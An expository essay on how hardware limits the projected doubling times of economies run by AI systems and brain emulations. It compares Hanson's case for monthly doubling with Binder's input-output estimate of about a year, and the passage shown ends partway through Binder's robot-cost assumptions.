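# Hardware assumptions behind projected doubling times of digital-mind economies

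## What it means for an economy of copied minds to double

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. The term covers both AI systems able to do human work and emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and work as those people would. An economy whose workers were digital minds could make new workers in factories, whereas today's economy waits about twenty years for each new worker to grow up. Several economists and AI researchers have estimated how fast such an economy would grow. They usually express this as a doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double, and their estimates range from about a month to several decades. Much of the disagreement is about hardware, specifically how quickly people or robots could build the chip factories, power plants and machine tools that a growing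 population of minds would need.

The economist Robin Hanson has done the most to work out the emulation version. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the basic method, which is to train one em (an emulated human mind) to do a job and then copy it a million times.

Nobody is close to having a brain emulation, or em, to train. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary does not qualify, even if it writes just like the diarist. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. The largest brain map so far, described in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), covers a male fruit fly, and an emulation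 needs more than a wiring map. The first digital minds will therefore probably be AI systems. This matters little for the arithmetic of growth, except that AI systems and emulations may need very different amounts of computing.

(Some authors ask more of the term. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, looks for traits such as lasting goals and a stable personality, because his interest is in which systems might deserve moral consideration. For growth, only the work counts.)

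### Copying a mind and running it

A stored digital mind is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. The remaining price of the millionth copy is presumably for hardware, since a stored copy does no work. Running it takes chips, electricity, cooling, and a building.

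In an interview with Future Thinkers, Robin Hanson said that doubling an em's speed takes twice the hardware and energy. If so, a fixed bank of computers could run a thousand ems at human speed or one em at a thousand times human speed, and produce about the same hours of thought either way. A count of ems is therefore of little use without their speed.

The count also depends on which mind is running. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware of the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions running models that need less computation. The research group Epoch AI had earlier tried counting by work done. It divided the tokens (word fragments) that a lab's models process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing, and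 got about 7 million digital workers for the tasks that AI could then do.

The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) lists a "compute overhang" among the things that could make the population of digital minds jump, meaning that by the time anyone can create one such mind, enough computers will exist to run many, because owners can switch over the machines they used for training. The number of minds could then double several times in a few weeks through copying alone, without any new construction, but this growth would stop once the existing machines were fully used.

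### Three quantities that can double

Estimates of how fast a digital-mind economy would "double" often conflate three quantities: the number of minds running, the total value of what the economy produces (roughly what GDP measures), and physical output, such as tons of steel, kilowatt-hours, chips and robots. These can double at different rates, as they already do in the AI industry.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the industry's capacity to run AI agents with its raw computing capacity. Raw capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year, doubling about every nine months. The capacity to run agents doubled faster, every five to six months, because each unit of computing also came to support more agents.

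Economic value can also grow at a different rate from hardware. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated three growth rates for the United States in 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI computing rose about 144% a year, physical computing about 213%, and AI output adjusted for quality more than 2,000%. These rates imply doubling times of roughly nine months, seven months and under three months, all for the same data centers. The last figure depends heavily on falling prices for a given benchmark score, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that nobody knows how well benchmark scores track economic usefulness. US investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Yet the measured effect on GDP growth is modest, partly because the statistics miss value that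 American firms create by designing chips that other companies make abroad.

Hanson's doubling times are for the world economy's total product, while Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, forecasts physical output. Binder doesn't convert that output into GDP, arguing that once machines make everything, including more machines, prices fall so far that the conversion means little. Hanson's doubling time of a month and Binder's of a year therefore measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is far too wide for definitions alone to explain.

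The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. This doesn't mean a digital-mind economy is already growing faster than the one-year estimates, because today's AI sector does not reproduce itself. Korinek and McKelvey picture it as an island that imports its chips, buildings, electricity and labor from the human economy. They put the island's GDP in 2025 at about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. A sector that size can grow much faster than the economy supplying it for a while, but an economy made up of digital minds and their factories would have no outside economy to supply it.

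### From doubling times to growth rates

Doubling times are easy to picture and awkward to calculate with, so most of the literature works with a continuous growth rate, written λ:

λ = 0.693 ÷ doubling time in years

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Doubling time | Growth rate λ (per year) | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 1.15 |
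| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 4,096 |

Hanson puts the world economy's current doubling time at fifteen years. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year (2^12), while one that doubles every year only grows twofold. The two forecasts therefore differ by a factor of twelve in growth rate, but by a factor of about two thousand in the size of the economy after one year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* treats growth of 30% a year, which means doubling every 2.6 years, as wholly unprecedented. Even the middle position in this debate is well outside the historical record.

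### The simplest growth relation

What sets λ? Most of the arguments start from physical capital, the long-lived produced goods that an economy uses to make other goods: factories, machines, power plants, computers. In the simplest version,

λ = s × p − δ

where p is the new capital that each unit of existing capital can make in a year, s is the savings rate (the share of output that the economy reinvests instead of consuming), and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

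Suppose an economy has $100 of capital, makes $80 of goods a year and loses 10% of its capital to wear each year. If it reinvests everything, its growth rate λ is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and it doubles in almost exactly a year. (Adding $70 once would bring capital to only $170, but new machines start making more machines before the year ends.) If its people consume half of what it makes, λ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and doubling takes 2.3 years. If they consume four-fifths, which is about what Binder says people do now, λ is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 and doubling takes more than eleven years. With the same machines, cutting the savings rate to a fifth cuts growth to less than a tenth, because the economy still loses 10% of its capital to wear each year.

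Real figures are close to these. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) notes that US manufacturing in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value, which makes p about 0.48. It divides capital by output to get a doubling time of about two years. Strictly, that is a payback time, the time capital needs to produce as much as it cost. Compounding would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years, and subtracting 10% for wear would bring it back up to 1.8, so the two-year estimate is close partly by luck.

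Under the same relation, monthly doubling would require p to be about 8.4, assuming full reinvestment and the same wear. The whole stock of factories, mines, power plants and computers would have to produce output equal to its own value about every six weeks, compared with every fifteen months in the worked example. The relation also assumes that new capital starts producing as soon as someone pays for it, but no factory starts that soon.

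### Why extra machines do not pay today

In the example p stayed at 0.8 however much capital piled up. In today's economy it would fall, because somebody has to operate the machines. Economists often describe this with a formula in which output depends on capital K and labor L:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

A stands for technology, and the exponents reflect that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. If capital doubles while the workforce stays fixed, output rises only 26%, and p falls from 0.8 to about 0.5. At a savings rate of one-fifth, reinvestment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is just enough to replace what wears out, so growth stops after capital has doubled once. Saving more only delays this. An economy that reinvested all its output would stop growing once its capital had grown about 23-fold, by which point its output would not quite have tripled.

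People do not already reinvest everything in factories because additional factories would stand idle for lack of staff, as Binder points out. Most investment therefore goes to replacing old equipment, and growth has to come mainly from raising A, the level of technology. Hanson makes the same point in his essay *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

If factories can also make the workers, L doubles whenever K does, so output doubles too and p stays the same. The formula becomes output = A × K, which economists call an AK model, and the economy can keep growing at the same rate until it runs short of something else, such as ore or land. Computers and robots count as capital, so p is somewhat lower than it would be if labor were free, by an amount that depends on how much computing each mind needs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several families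 of growth models and finds it a robust result that the growth rate rises dramatically once machines can make more of themselves, even if nobody automates research.

Open Philanthropy assesses a historical version of the argument. In this account, richer societies had more children before the late nineteenth century, so more output led to more workers and growth could speed up. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, and this link broke. If workers could be made in factories, more output would again lead to more workers.

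All this assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task production needs, including physical ones. An em in a data center cannot pour concrete. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That seems plausible, but the robots would still have to be built. Forethought stresses that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, while building the first few million robots would take years.

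### From ore to a running mind

The hardware that runs a digital mind starts with mining. Miners dig quartz, copper, iron ore and bauxite, and refiners turn the quartz into silicon pure enough for wafers. A fab, which is a factory that makes computer chips, prints circuits on the wafers, using extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns. An advanced AI chip combines three parts that Epoch AI tracks separately: logic dies, which do the arithmetic; stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two on one base. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, construction crews build a data center with transformers and cooling equipment, and power plants and transmission lines supply the electricity. All of this must be in place before someone can load the file and start the mind. Li and Bye name memory as the current bottleneck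 in making the hardware, and they warn that slow data center construction could delay its use. Better software can run more minds on the same chips, and spare capacity can cover a shortage for a time, but an economy that keeps doubling its physical output has to keep doubling every part of this supply chain, including the factories that make the machines for the other factories.

Hanson's best guess is that an economy of copied minds would double about every month. Binder, Forethought and others who assume full automation with roughly today's production methods expect doubling to take about a year. Skeptics expect it to take several years or decades, because they think physical capital, or work that machines cannot take over, will limit growth however cheap minds become.

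## The case for doubling every month

Hanson has given three independent arguments for monthly doubling, only one of which is about hardware. He extrapolates from past jumps in economic growth, mathematically models an economy whose computers can do human jobs, and, in *The Age of Em*, estimates how quickly factories can reproduce themselves.

### Foragers, farmers and industry

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, the best-known version of the historical argument, divides the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming communities did. Each change from one era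 to the next took much less time than the older economy had needed to double once.

Hanson wrote that if growth sped up by a similar factor again, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". If the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling yearly within three years of the first clear departure from trend, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

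Hanson's essay *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) explains the eras by what was scarcest in each. Foragers ran short of food sources, farmers ran short of good land, and industrial economies run short of skilled workers. Brain emulations would end that last shortage. This is a decent reason to expect some jump in growth, but not to expect a factor of 100 rather than a factor of 5.

The arithmetic in the 2008 article is also slightly off. Dividing fifteen years by the stated speed-ups of 60 and 250 gives three months and about three weeks. The article's shorter range probably comes from the research behind it, which Hanson set out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC, and he tried two ways of combining the eras. One adds several exponentials together. The other uses a "constant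 elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula, with an extra parameter for how gradually each era gives way to the next.

| Doubling time | Sum of exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed intermediate mode | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
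| Next era, if past speed-ups repeat | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The CES version estimates industry's own doubling time at 6.3 years, shorter than any the world economy has achieved. It treats the observed 15 years as a halfway stage in a slow transition from farming. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes Hanson describing six years as the "real" industrial doubling time that the world is still approaching. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives about five and a half weeks, and dividing it by 250 gives about nine days, close to the range of "a week to a month".

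The range of projected doubling times depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson prefers the CES version to the simple sum, but the two fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. The simple sum allows a next doubling time of under three weeks to four years. When Hanson announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave the range as one month to four years. On these figures, the historical data are about as compatible with Binder's doubling time of a year as with Hanson's of a month.

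### How much weight the history can bear

Hanson's forecast treats the next speed-up as another draw from the same distribution as past transitions between economies. There have been only two transitions between human economies, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier era, and so few draws reveal little about a distribution. A commenter on *Phase Transitions and AGI* similarly objects that even if growth does come in a sequence of exponential eras, there is very little information about how long each one lasts.

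The early data are worse. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates, about 10,000 people around two million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The geneticists who made these estimates had concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred world product for those times from population, using an assumed relation between population growth and income per person. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a researcher who has built a far more elaborate statistical model of the same history than Hanson's doubts that "fancy math" adds much to verbal debate when the data are this bad.

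Estimates of economic growth differ even for the recent past. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes average world growth of 2.8% a year for the twentieth century, which compounds to about a 16-fold increase. Hanson's series shows a 37-fold increase over the same period. If industry doubles every 25 years, as the 2.8% figure implies, speed-ups of 60 to 250 times would shorten the doubling time to between five months and five weeks.

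Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to pre-1900 data and comparing their forecasts with later growth. The simple sum predicted a 35-fold increase over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The CES version predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial mode around 2060, while the fit to the full data put it at 2020. Hanson concluded that these models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. That seems fair, but the CES version, which he prefers and which produces doubling times of a couple of weeks, did worse on this test.

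World growth in the 2020s has been about 3% a year, below the rate of about 5.5% implied by a CES transition with a midpoint in 2020. At the midpoint, the growth rate is the average of the old and new rates, which here is (0.1% + 11%) ÷ 2.

Open Philanthropy assesses another account of the same history, in which growth accelerated fairly continuously until birth rates fell and has been roughly constant since about 1900. On this view, the past contains no standard size of jump to extrapolate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) presents strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Productivity is only one part of output, so this doesn't refute Hanson's eras, but it makes a fixed doubling time within each era look less like a law.

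For a forecast about digital minds, though, the main gap is that neither curve includes hardware as a variable, so the fit would be the same whether a chip factory took three weeks or three years to build.

### The projection for 2025

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper written in 1998 and later dated 2001, Hanson cited his own projection from historical trends. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, a date that has now passed. He noted that the uncertainty was large and that, coincidentally, hardware trends suggested computers as powerful as the human brain would become cheap at roughly the same time.

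An economy that doubles every one to two years grows by 41% to 100% a year. The world economy actually grows by about 3% a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. Some people in the AI industry still forecast the faster growth, but at a later date. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for economic doublings in the 2030s, which they interpret as growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas also call themselves extremely bullish on AI, but they suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they consider even that massive.

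A median forecast leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later, so the miss in 2025 is not much of a refutation by itself. But Hanson's method never gave a stable date. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that on historical trends fast growth was about a century and a half away, unless some technology greatly raised the return on investment. The 2000 revision of his growth-modes paper gave possible dates from 1963 to 2162, several of them already in the past. In 2008 he wrote that a transition looked overdue compared with earlier human eras, and due by about 2075 compared with the era of brain growth. The miss in 2025 is a good reason to ignore the dates, but it is weaker evidence about how fast an economy would grow after a transition.

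### A model with machine workers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* also contains the growth model. It starts from a formula much like the one for today's economy, with computers as a separate input:

output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

L is labor. K is ordinary capital, in which Hanson includes education as well as factories and roads. M is ordinary computers, the kind that help people do their jobs without replacing them. The exponents are roughly the shares of output that each input earns. They add up to less than one, and the easiest way to think of the missing share is as the income of things nobody can make more of, such as land and ores. (Hanson just calls it diminishing returns.)

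To turn this into a growth rate, let *a* be the growth rate of general technology, *n* the growth rate of the human population and *c* the rate at which computer prices fall. If interest rates are steady, investors keep ordinary capital growing at the same rate as output, λ. Computers grow faster than that, at λ + *c*, because the same money buys more of them each year. Human labor grows only at *n*. So

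λ = a + αn + βλ + γ(λ + c)

and collecting the λ terms gives

λ = (a + αn + γc) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Now suppose computers become able to do human jobs. Labor is then something people can buy at computer prices, so it grows at λ + *c* as well, and the equation becomes

λ = (a + (α + γ)c) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

The numerator is bigger because falling computer prices now cut the cost of labor, and the denominator is smaller because labor now also grows with the economy.

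Hanson's example gives labor a share of 0.25, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, so *c* = 0.693 ÷ 2 = 0.347. Without machine workers,

λ = (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ 0.48 = 0.0207 ÷ 0.48 = 0.043

which is 4.3% a year, a doubling every 16 years. With them,

λ = (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23 = 0.104 ÷ 0.23 = 0.45

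which is 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months. The number of machine minds grows at λ + *c*, or about 80% a year, so it doubles in about ten months.

Hanson then varies the example:

| Case | Growth rate λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 0.043 | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Machine workers, but jobs only humans can do keep 5% of output | 0.31 | 27 months |
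| Machine workers, all three shares 20% higher | 1.5 | under 6 months |

In the last row he also lowers general technology growth to about 0.35% a year so that the economy without machine workers still grows at its usual rate.

None of these cases gives a doubling time near a month. Most of the acceleration in this model comes from assuming that machine workers keep getting cheaper. If computer prices stopped falling, *c* would be zero, and the economy with machine workers would grow at 0.01 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same rate as today's economy with falling prices. Without machine workers or falling prices, it would grow at 2.9%, so being able to make workers in factories accounts for an increase of about half, and their falling price accounts for the rest of the tenfold increase. Hanson's 2008 article divides the increase similarly. He estimates that making and retiring machine workers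 as needed could "easily double or quadruple growth rates", which would mean doubling every four to eight years, and he expects the rest to come from falling computer costs and faster innovation.

Hanson also tried letting technology improve with experience, so that faster growth brings faster progress. This makes the results very sensitive to the human share of output. If machines take over enough work to cut that share from 25% to 24.1%, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, growth never settles at a steady rate and keeps accelerating. An economy so close to the line between normal growth and explosion seems unlikely, and Hanson left this effect out of his main results.

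### What the model assumes about hardware

Hanson meant his example to be conservative. Technology doesn't improve faster when the economy grows faster, and returns diminish when all inputs increase together. On hardware, though, the assumptions are generous:

- Producers can make any kind of capital instantly, and it starts working at once. A power plant takes no longer than a spreadsheet.
- Capital never wears out. This hardly matters at monthly doubling if 10% of capital wears out each year, but *The Age of Em* expects builders in a fast-growing economy to switch to less durable equipment, so wear would rise.
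- Computer prices keep halving on schedule, no matter how many computers people buy.
- Every kind of capital takes the same mix of inputs to make, so no special factory or material can hold up the rest.
- A machine intelligence can do physical work too, given what Hanson calls a well-engineered android body, and the cost of the body doesn't appear separately.

The equation also compares two steady states without modeling the transition between them. In a more detailed version, machines take over jobs gradually. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years, provided that humans' relative advantage varies only threefold across those jobs.

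### Solving for a month

What would the model need in order to produce monthly doubling? Take the 20% higher shares, so that ordinary capital gets 0.6 of output. Call the share that goes to things nobody can reproduce *r*. That leaves 0.4 − *r* for computers and machine workers, and the equation becomes

λ = (a + (0.4 − r)c) ÷ r

Monthly doubling means λ = 8.32. With *a* = 0.0035 and *c* = 0.347,

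8.32r = 0.0035 + 0.139 − 0.347r

8.67r = 0.142

r = 0.016

For the economy to double every month, inputs that cannot be reproduced would have to earn about 1.6% of output. The share is 23% in Hanson's main example and 7.6% in his fastest one. It has to cover land, ores and any jobs reserved for humans by law or taste, since factories can't make more humans. The doubling time is extremely sensitive to the share in this range, since a share of 5% gives more than three months and a share of 1% gives 18 days. Nobody knows the share to within a few percentage points for an economy that doesn't exist yet. In *Brain Emulation Economies*, Hanson argues that ems would have enormous room to grow before raw materials and real estate constrained them, which would favor a small share, at least early on.

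Monthly doubling depends on falling computer prices as well as cheap land. If computer prices stopped falling, the same settings would give λ = 0.0035 ÷ 0.016, about 0.2, and a doubling time of more than three years.

The model also implicitly requires that all capital together be worth at most about six weeks of output. Investors who save as in Hanson's example want a return above the economy's growth rate, here more than 832% a year. If ordinary capital earns 0.6 of output at that return, it can be worth at most 0.6 ÷ 8.32 = 0.072 years of output, or 26 days. A similar calculation for computers and machine workers gives 16 days. The total matches the condition imposed by the simple relation between capital and growth. The model meets this requirement only because its formula lets more computing make up for fewer factories and power plants, without limit.

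Real production often allows less substitution between inputs than Hanson's formula does. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, imagined a factory that clones itself whenever a human pushes a button. However cheap everything else becomes, the number of factories eventually can't grow faster than the number of people available to push buttons. Under Hanson's formula, button-pushers who took an extra 1% of output would stretch a one-month doubling time to about seven weeks, but the economy would still grow far faster than their numbers.

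### How fast factories can copy themselves

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson does argue from hardware. He starts with a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in about three days of constant use. If the other half took no longer, the printer could copy itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it could copy itself in five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing technology can replicate itself in somewhere between a few weeks and a few months. He then adds the historical comparison, which he admits is "only a weak clue", and makes an assumption for the rest of the book, writing "I choose an economic doubling time of 1 month." The economist Bryan Caplan quoted the growth passage at length at Econlib (2016).

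Only the three days was measured. The time for the other half is assumed, and that half of the printer includes its motors and electronics, which no 3D printer makes. The estimate also leaves out making the plastic, generating the power and putting up a building, all of which a self-sufficient economy would have to do. Published designs for machines that would copy themselves more completely are slower. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, NASA's 100-ton lunar factory, proposed in the early 1980s, would have needed a year, and machines a meter or more across may generally need months or years unless they can manufacture at the nanoscale. Nobody has built any of these designs, so they are weak evidence too.

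Hanson has also made this claim in terms of mass and capital. The chapter summary for *The Age of Em* bases the estimate on how long factories take to duplicate their mass. In his later post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories today can usually double capital within "a few weeks to a few months", without giving an example or source. Components, mass and capital are different measures. A steelworks can produce its own weight in steel long before it has produced enough value to pay for another steelworks.

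The capital version is the one that matters for growth, and it is hard to reconcile with the payback time of about two years that Forethought calculated for US manufacturing. Hanson may be counting a factory's total shipments. A car plant may well ship cars worth as much as the plant within a few months, but most of that value comes from steel, parts and electronics that other factories made with their own capital. An estimate for the whole economy must count only the value added at each stage, or it will count the same steel several times. Another possible explanation is that factories built for speed and running all day without human staff could do much better than today's. That may be true, but the post describes present factories.

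*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* appeals to an AK model, which leaves no share of output for land or ores. With *r* at zero, the 1998 equation no longer gives a steady growth rate. Growth then depends directly on how fast capital can produce its own value, so the estimate of "a few weeks to a few months" is practically the forecast itself rather than supporting evidence for it.

### Hanson's replies

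Hanson answered Caplan in June 2016, and Econlib (2016) carries most of the exchange. Caplan had objected that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would hold growth back. Hanson replied that the same argument would have applied to the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, both of which happened. He accepts that today's economy tolerates many delays that would have to be removed, and that they would postpone the start of an em economy. His book is about what happens after people overcome such obstacles. He thinks they would have a strong motive to do so, because a city or nation that succeeded might quickly dominate the world.

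This works fairly well against zoning but less well against construction and manufacturing times. A government that badly wants a power plant still has to wait for the turbines, and when the economy doubles every month, even a delay of a few weeks matters a lot.

When people simply find the number absurd, Hanson usually answers that earlier transitions would have looked equally absurd beforehand. The economist Arnold Kling, who doubts that brain emulation is possible, made much the same point in a comment at Econlib (2008). He said that doubling every month would take ridiculously fast productivity gains by today's standards, but that the previous fifty years were ridiculously fast by the standards of 1500. Surprise is poor evidence about growth rates, but the same argument applies equally well to weekly or daily doubling.

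Hanson is less confident about monthly doubling than the headline number suggests. After his 2008 article opened with "I expect", he called the wording a bit too bold and said his last draft had only claimed that such a change "may" come. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, written after the book, describes monthly doubling as "plausible" under standard growth theory. It places the transition sometime in roughly the next century and expects the new era to last only a year or so before something else replaces it. Hanson has also moved away from the idea that AI will arrive soon. In a later interview, whose topics appear in The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he discussed full human-level AI as 60 to 90 years off, along with a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. These views about when machine workers will arrive leave open how fast factories could make more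 of them.

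## The case for doubling about once a year

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses official statistics on what US industry buys, owns and wears out to calculate how fast the whole system could copy itself. Hanson's hardware argument for monthly doubling starts instead from a single 3D printer. Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates a doubling time of about a year, assuming that machines do all the work and production methods otherwise stay the same. In May 2026 Binder revised the figures to treat robots and computers more realistically, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

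### What an input-output table records

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, list what every industry buys from every other industry in a year. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest full set describes 2017.

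Each column of the table gives the dollars of inputs that an industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel, glass and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of cars. The table leaves out the factories, which are still there at the end of the year, so Binder adds two more tables. One gives the physical capital that each industry holds per dollar of yearly output, and what that capital consists of. The other gives how much of it wears out each year.

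If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, all output has one of three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

An economy growing at rate λ has to add λ times its existing capital every year. Its growth rate is therefore limited by how much output remains after it has supplied its own inputs and replaced worn-out capital.

### A two-industry economy

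Imagine an economy with only two industries. One makes materials and the other makes machinery, and machinery is the only kind of capital.

| For each $1 of yearly output | Materials industry | Machinery industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Machine parts used up | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machinery owned | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Machinery worn out per year | $0.10 | $0.05 |

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machinery a year. This takes $30 of materials. The materials industry uses up 40% of its own product, so it has to make $50 to have $30 left. Together the two industries own $50 + $50 = $100 of machinery. Of the $100 of new machinery, they use up $25 as parts and need $10 to replace worn-out machines. The other $65 is new capital, so

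λ = 65 ÷ 100 = 0.65

and the economy doubles in about 13 months.

The economy grows this fast only with the right mix of industries. If the materials industry owned $60 of the machinery and the machinery industry $40, there would be $12 of surplus materials each year and λ would fall to 0.48. If the split were reversed, a third of the machinery industry would sit idle for lack of materials, and λ would be 0.50.

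### Why this is an eigenvalue problem

With hundreds of industries, nobody could find the best mix by trial and error. Let x be the list of every industry's output, and let A, D and K be the tables of inputs used up, capital worn out and capital owned. The three uses of output become

x = Ax + Dx + λKx

which rearranges to

(I − A − D)⁻¹ K x = (1/λ) x

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The left side is the total production needed to make a second copy of all the economy's capital, including the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and the upkeep of the machines that make them. The right side requires this production to have the same proportions as what the economy already makes. When a matrix changes only the size of a list and leaves its proportions alone, mathematicians call the list an eigenvector and the scaling factor an eigenvalue. In the two-industry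 economy the eigenvalue is 1.54, which means that a second copy of the capital takes 1.54 years' worth of current output. Compounding shortens the doubling time to 13 months.

The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that one mix has positive output in every industry. Its growth rate is the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest the economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. *Input-Output Models in Economics* adds that if the recipes are linear and never change, an economy should settle into one long-run mix of goods, and the leading eigenvalue determines whether it then grows or shrinks. The US economy is far from its fastest-growing mix today, and Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the move toward it, which takes several years.

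The tables are in 2017 dollars, and full automation would change prices drastically, but price changes mostly don't affect the eigenvalue λ. If steel cost twice as much, other industries would spend twice as much on steel per dollar of output, while the steel industry would spend half as much on every other input per dollar of steel sold. The two changes cancel, so λ stays the same. This holds only if each industry makes a single uniform product, and real industries make a variety of products.

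### The calculation for the United States

Binder's tables cover 398 US industries. The capital data divide equipment and buildings into about 60 types, from trucks to warehouses. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and buildings 2–4%. Industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power utilities, so Binder adds those, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The model has no foreign trade, so the economy must make everything it now imports, using domestic industry's production methods.

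If labor were free and factories kept their present hours, λ would be 0.61. Other rich countries come out similar. Across sixteen of them, with coarser data, the average is 0.54, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. (Binder drops Ireland, where multinationals book profits from production elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look wrong.)

The hours are a large part of the result. Construction companies use their equipment for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, and many factories run only one or two shifts. In the two-industry economy, running every machine twice as long would halve the machinery needed per dollar of output and raise λ from 0.65 to 1.4. Binder uses four levels for the US economy:

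- current hours and output;
- full production, with no idle machines during the shifts that plants already staff;
- emergency utilization, the output that plants told the Census Bureau they could sustain in a national emergency, with time for maintenance and for equipment to cool;
- every hour of the week, with no downtime at all.

The last is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between emergency utilization and this maximum, because robots could do maintenance and change tools faster than human crews. These calculations assume that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilization and 9 points lower at the maximum. Neither reduction would change the result much.

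### Paying for the workers

Labor would not be free, because somebody would have to build the robots and computers. Binder adds them to the tables as two more industries, for a total of 400.

For physical work, Binder assumes a $30,000 humanoid robot that works nearly all the time and replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it would do roughly $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Nobody makes such a robot yet, so Binder models its production by combining the recipes for machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, and assumes that robot factories are like car factories. The $30,000 price is a guess at what the robot would cost if mass-produced. Part 1 says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Binder's later essay mentions a child-sized one at about $13,500.

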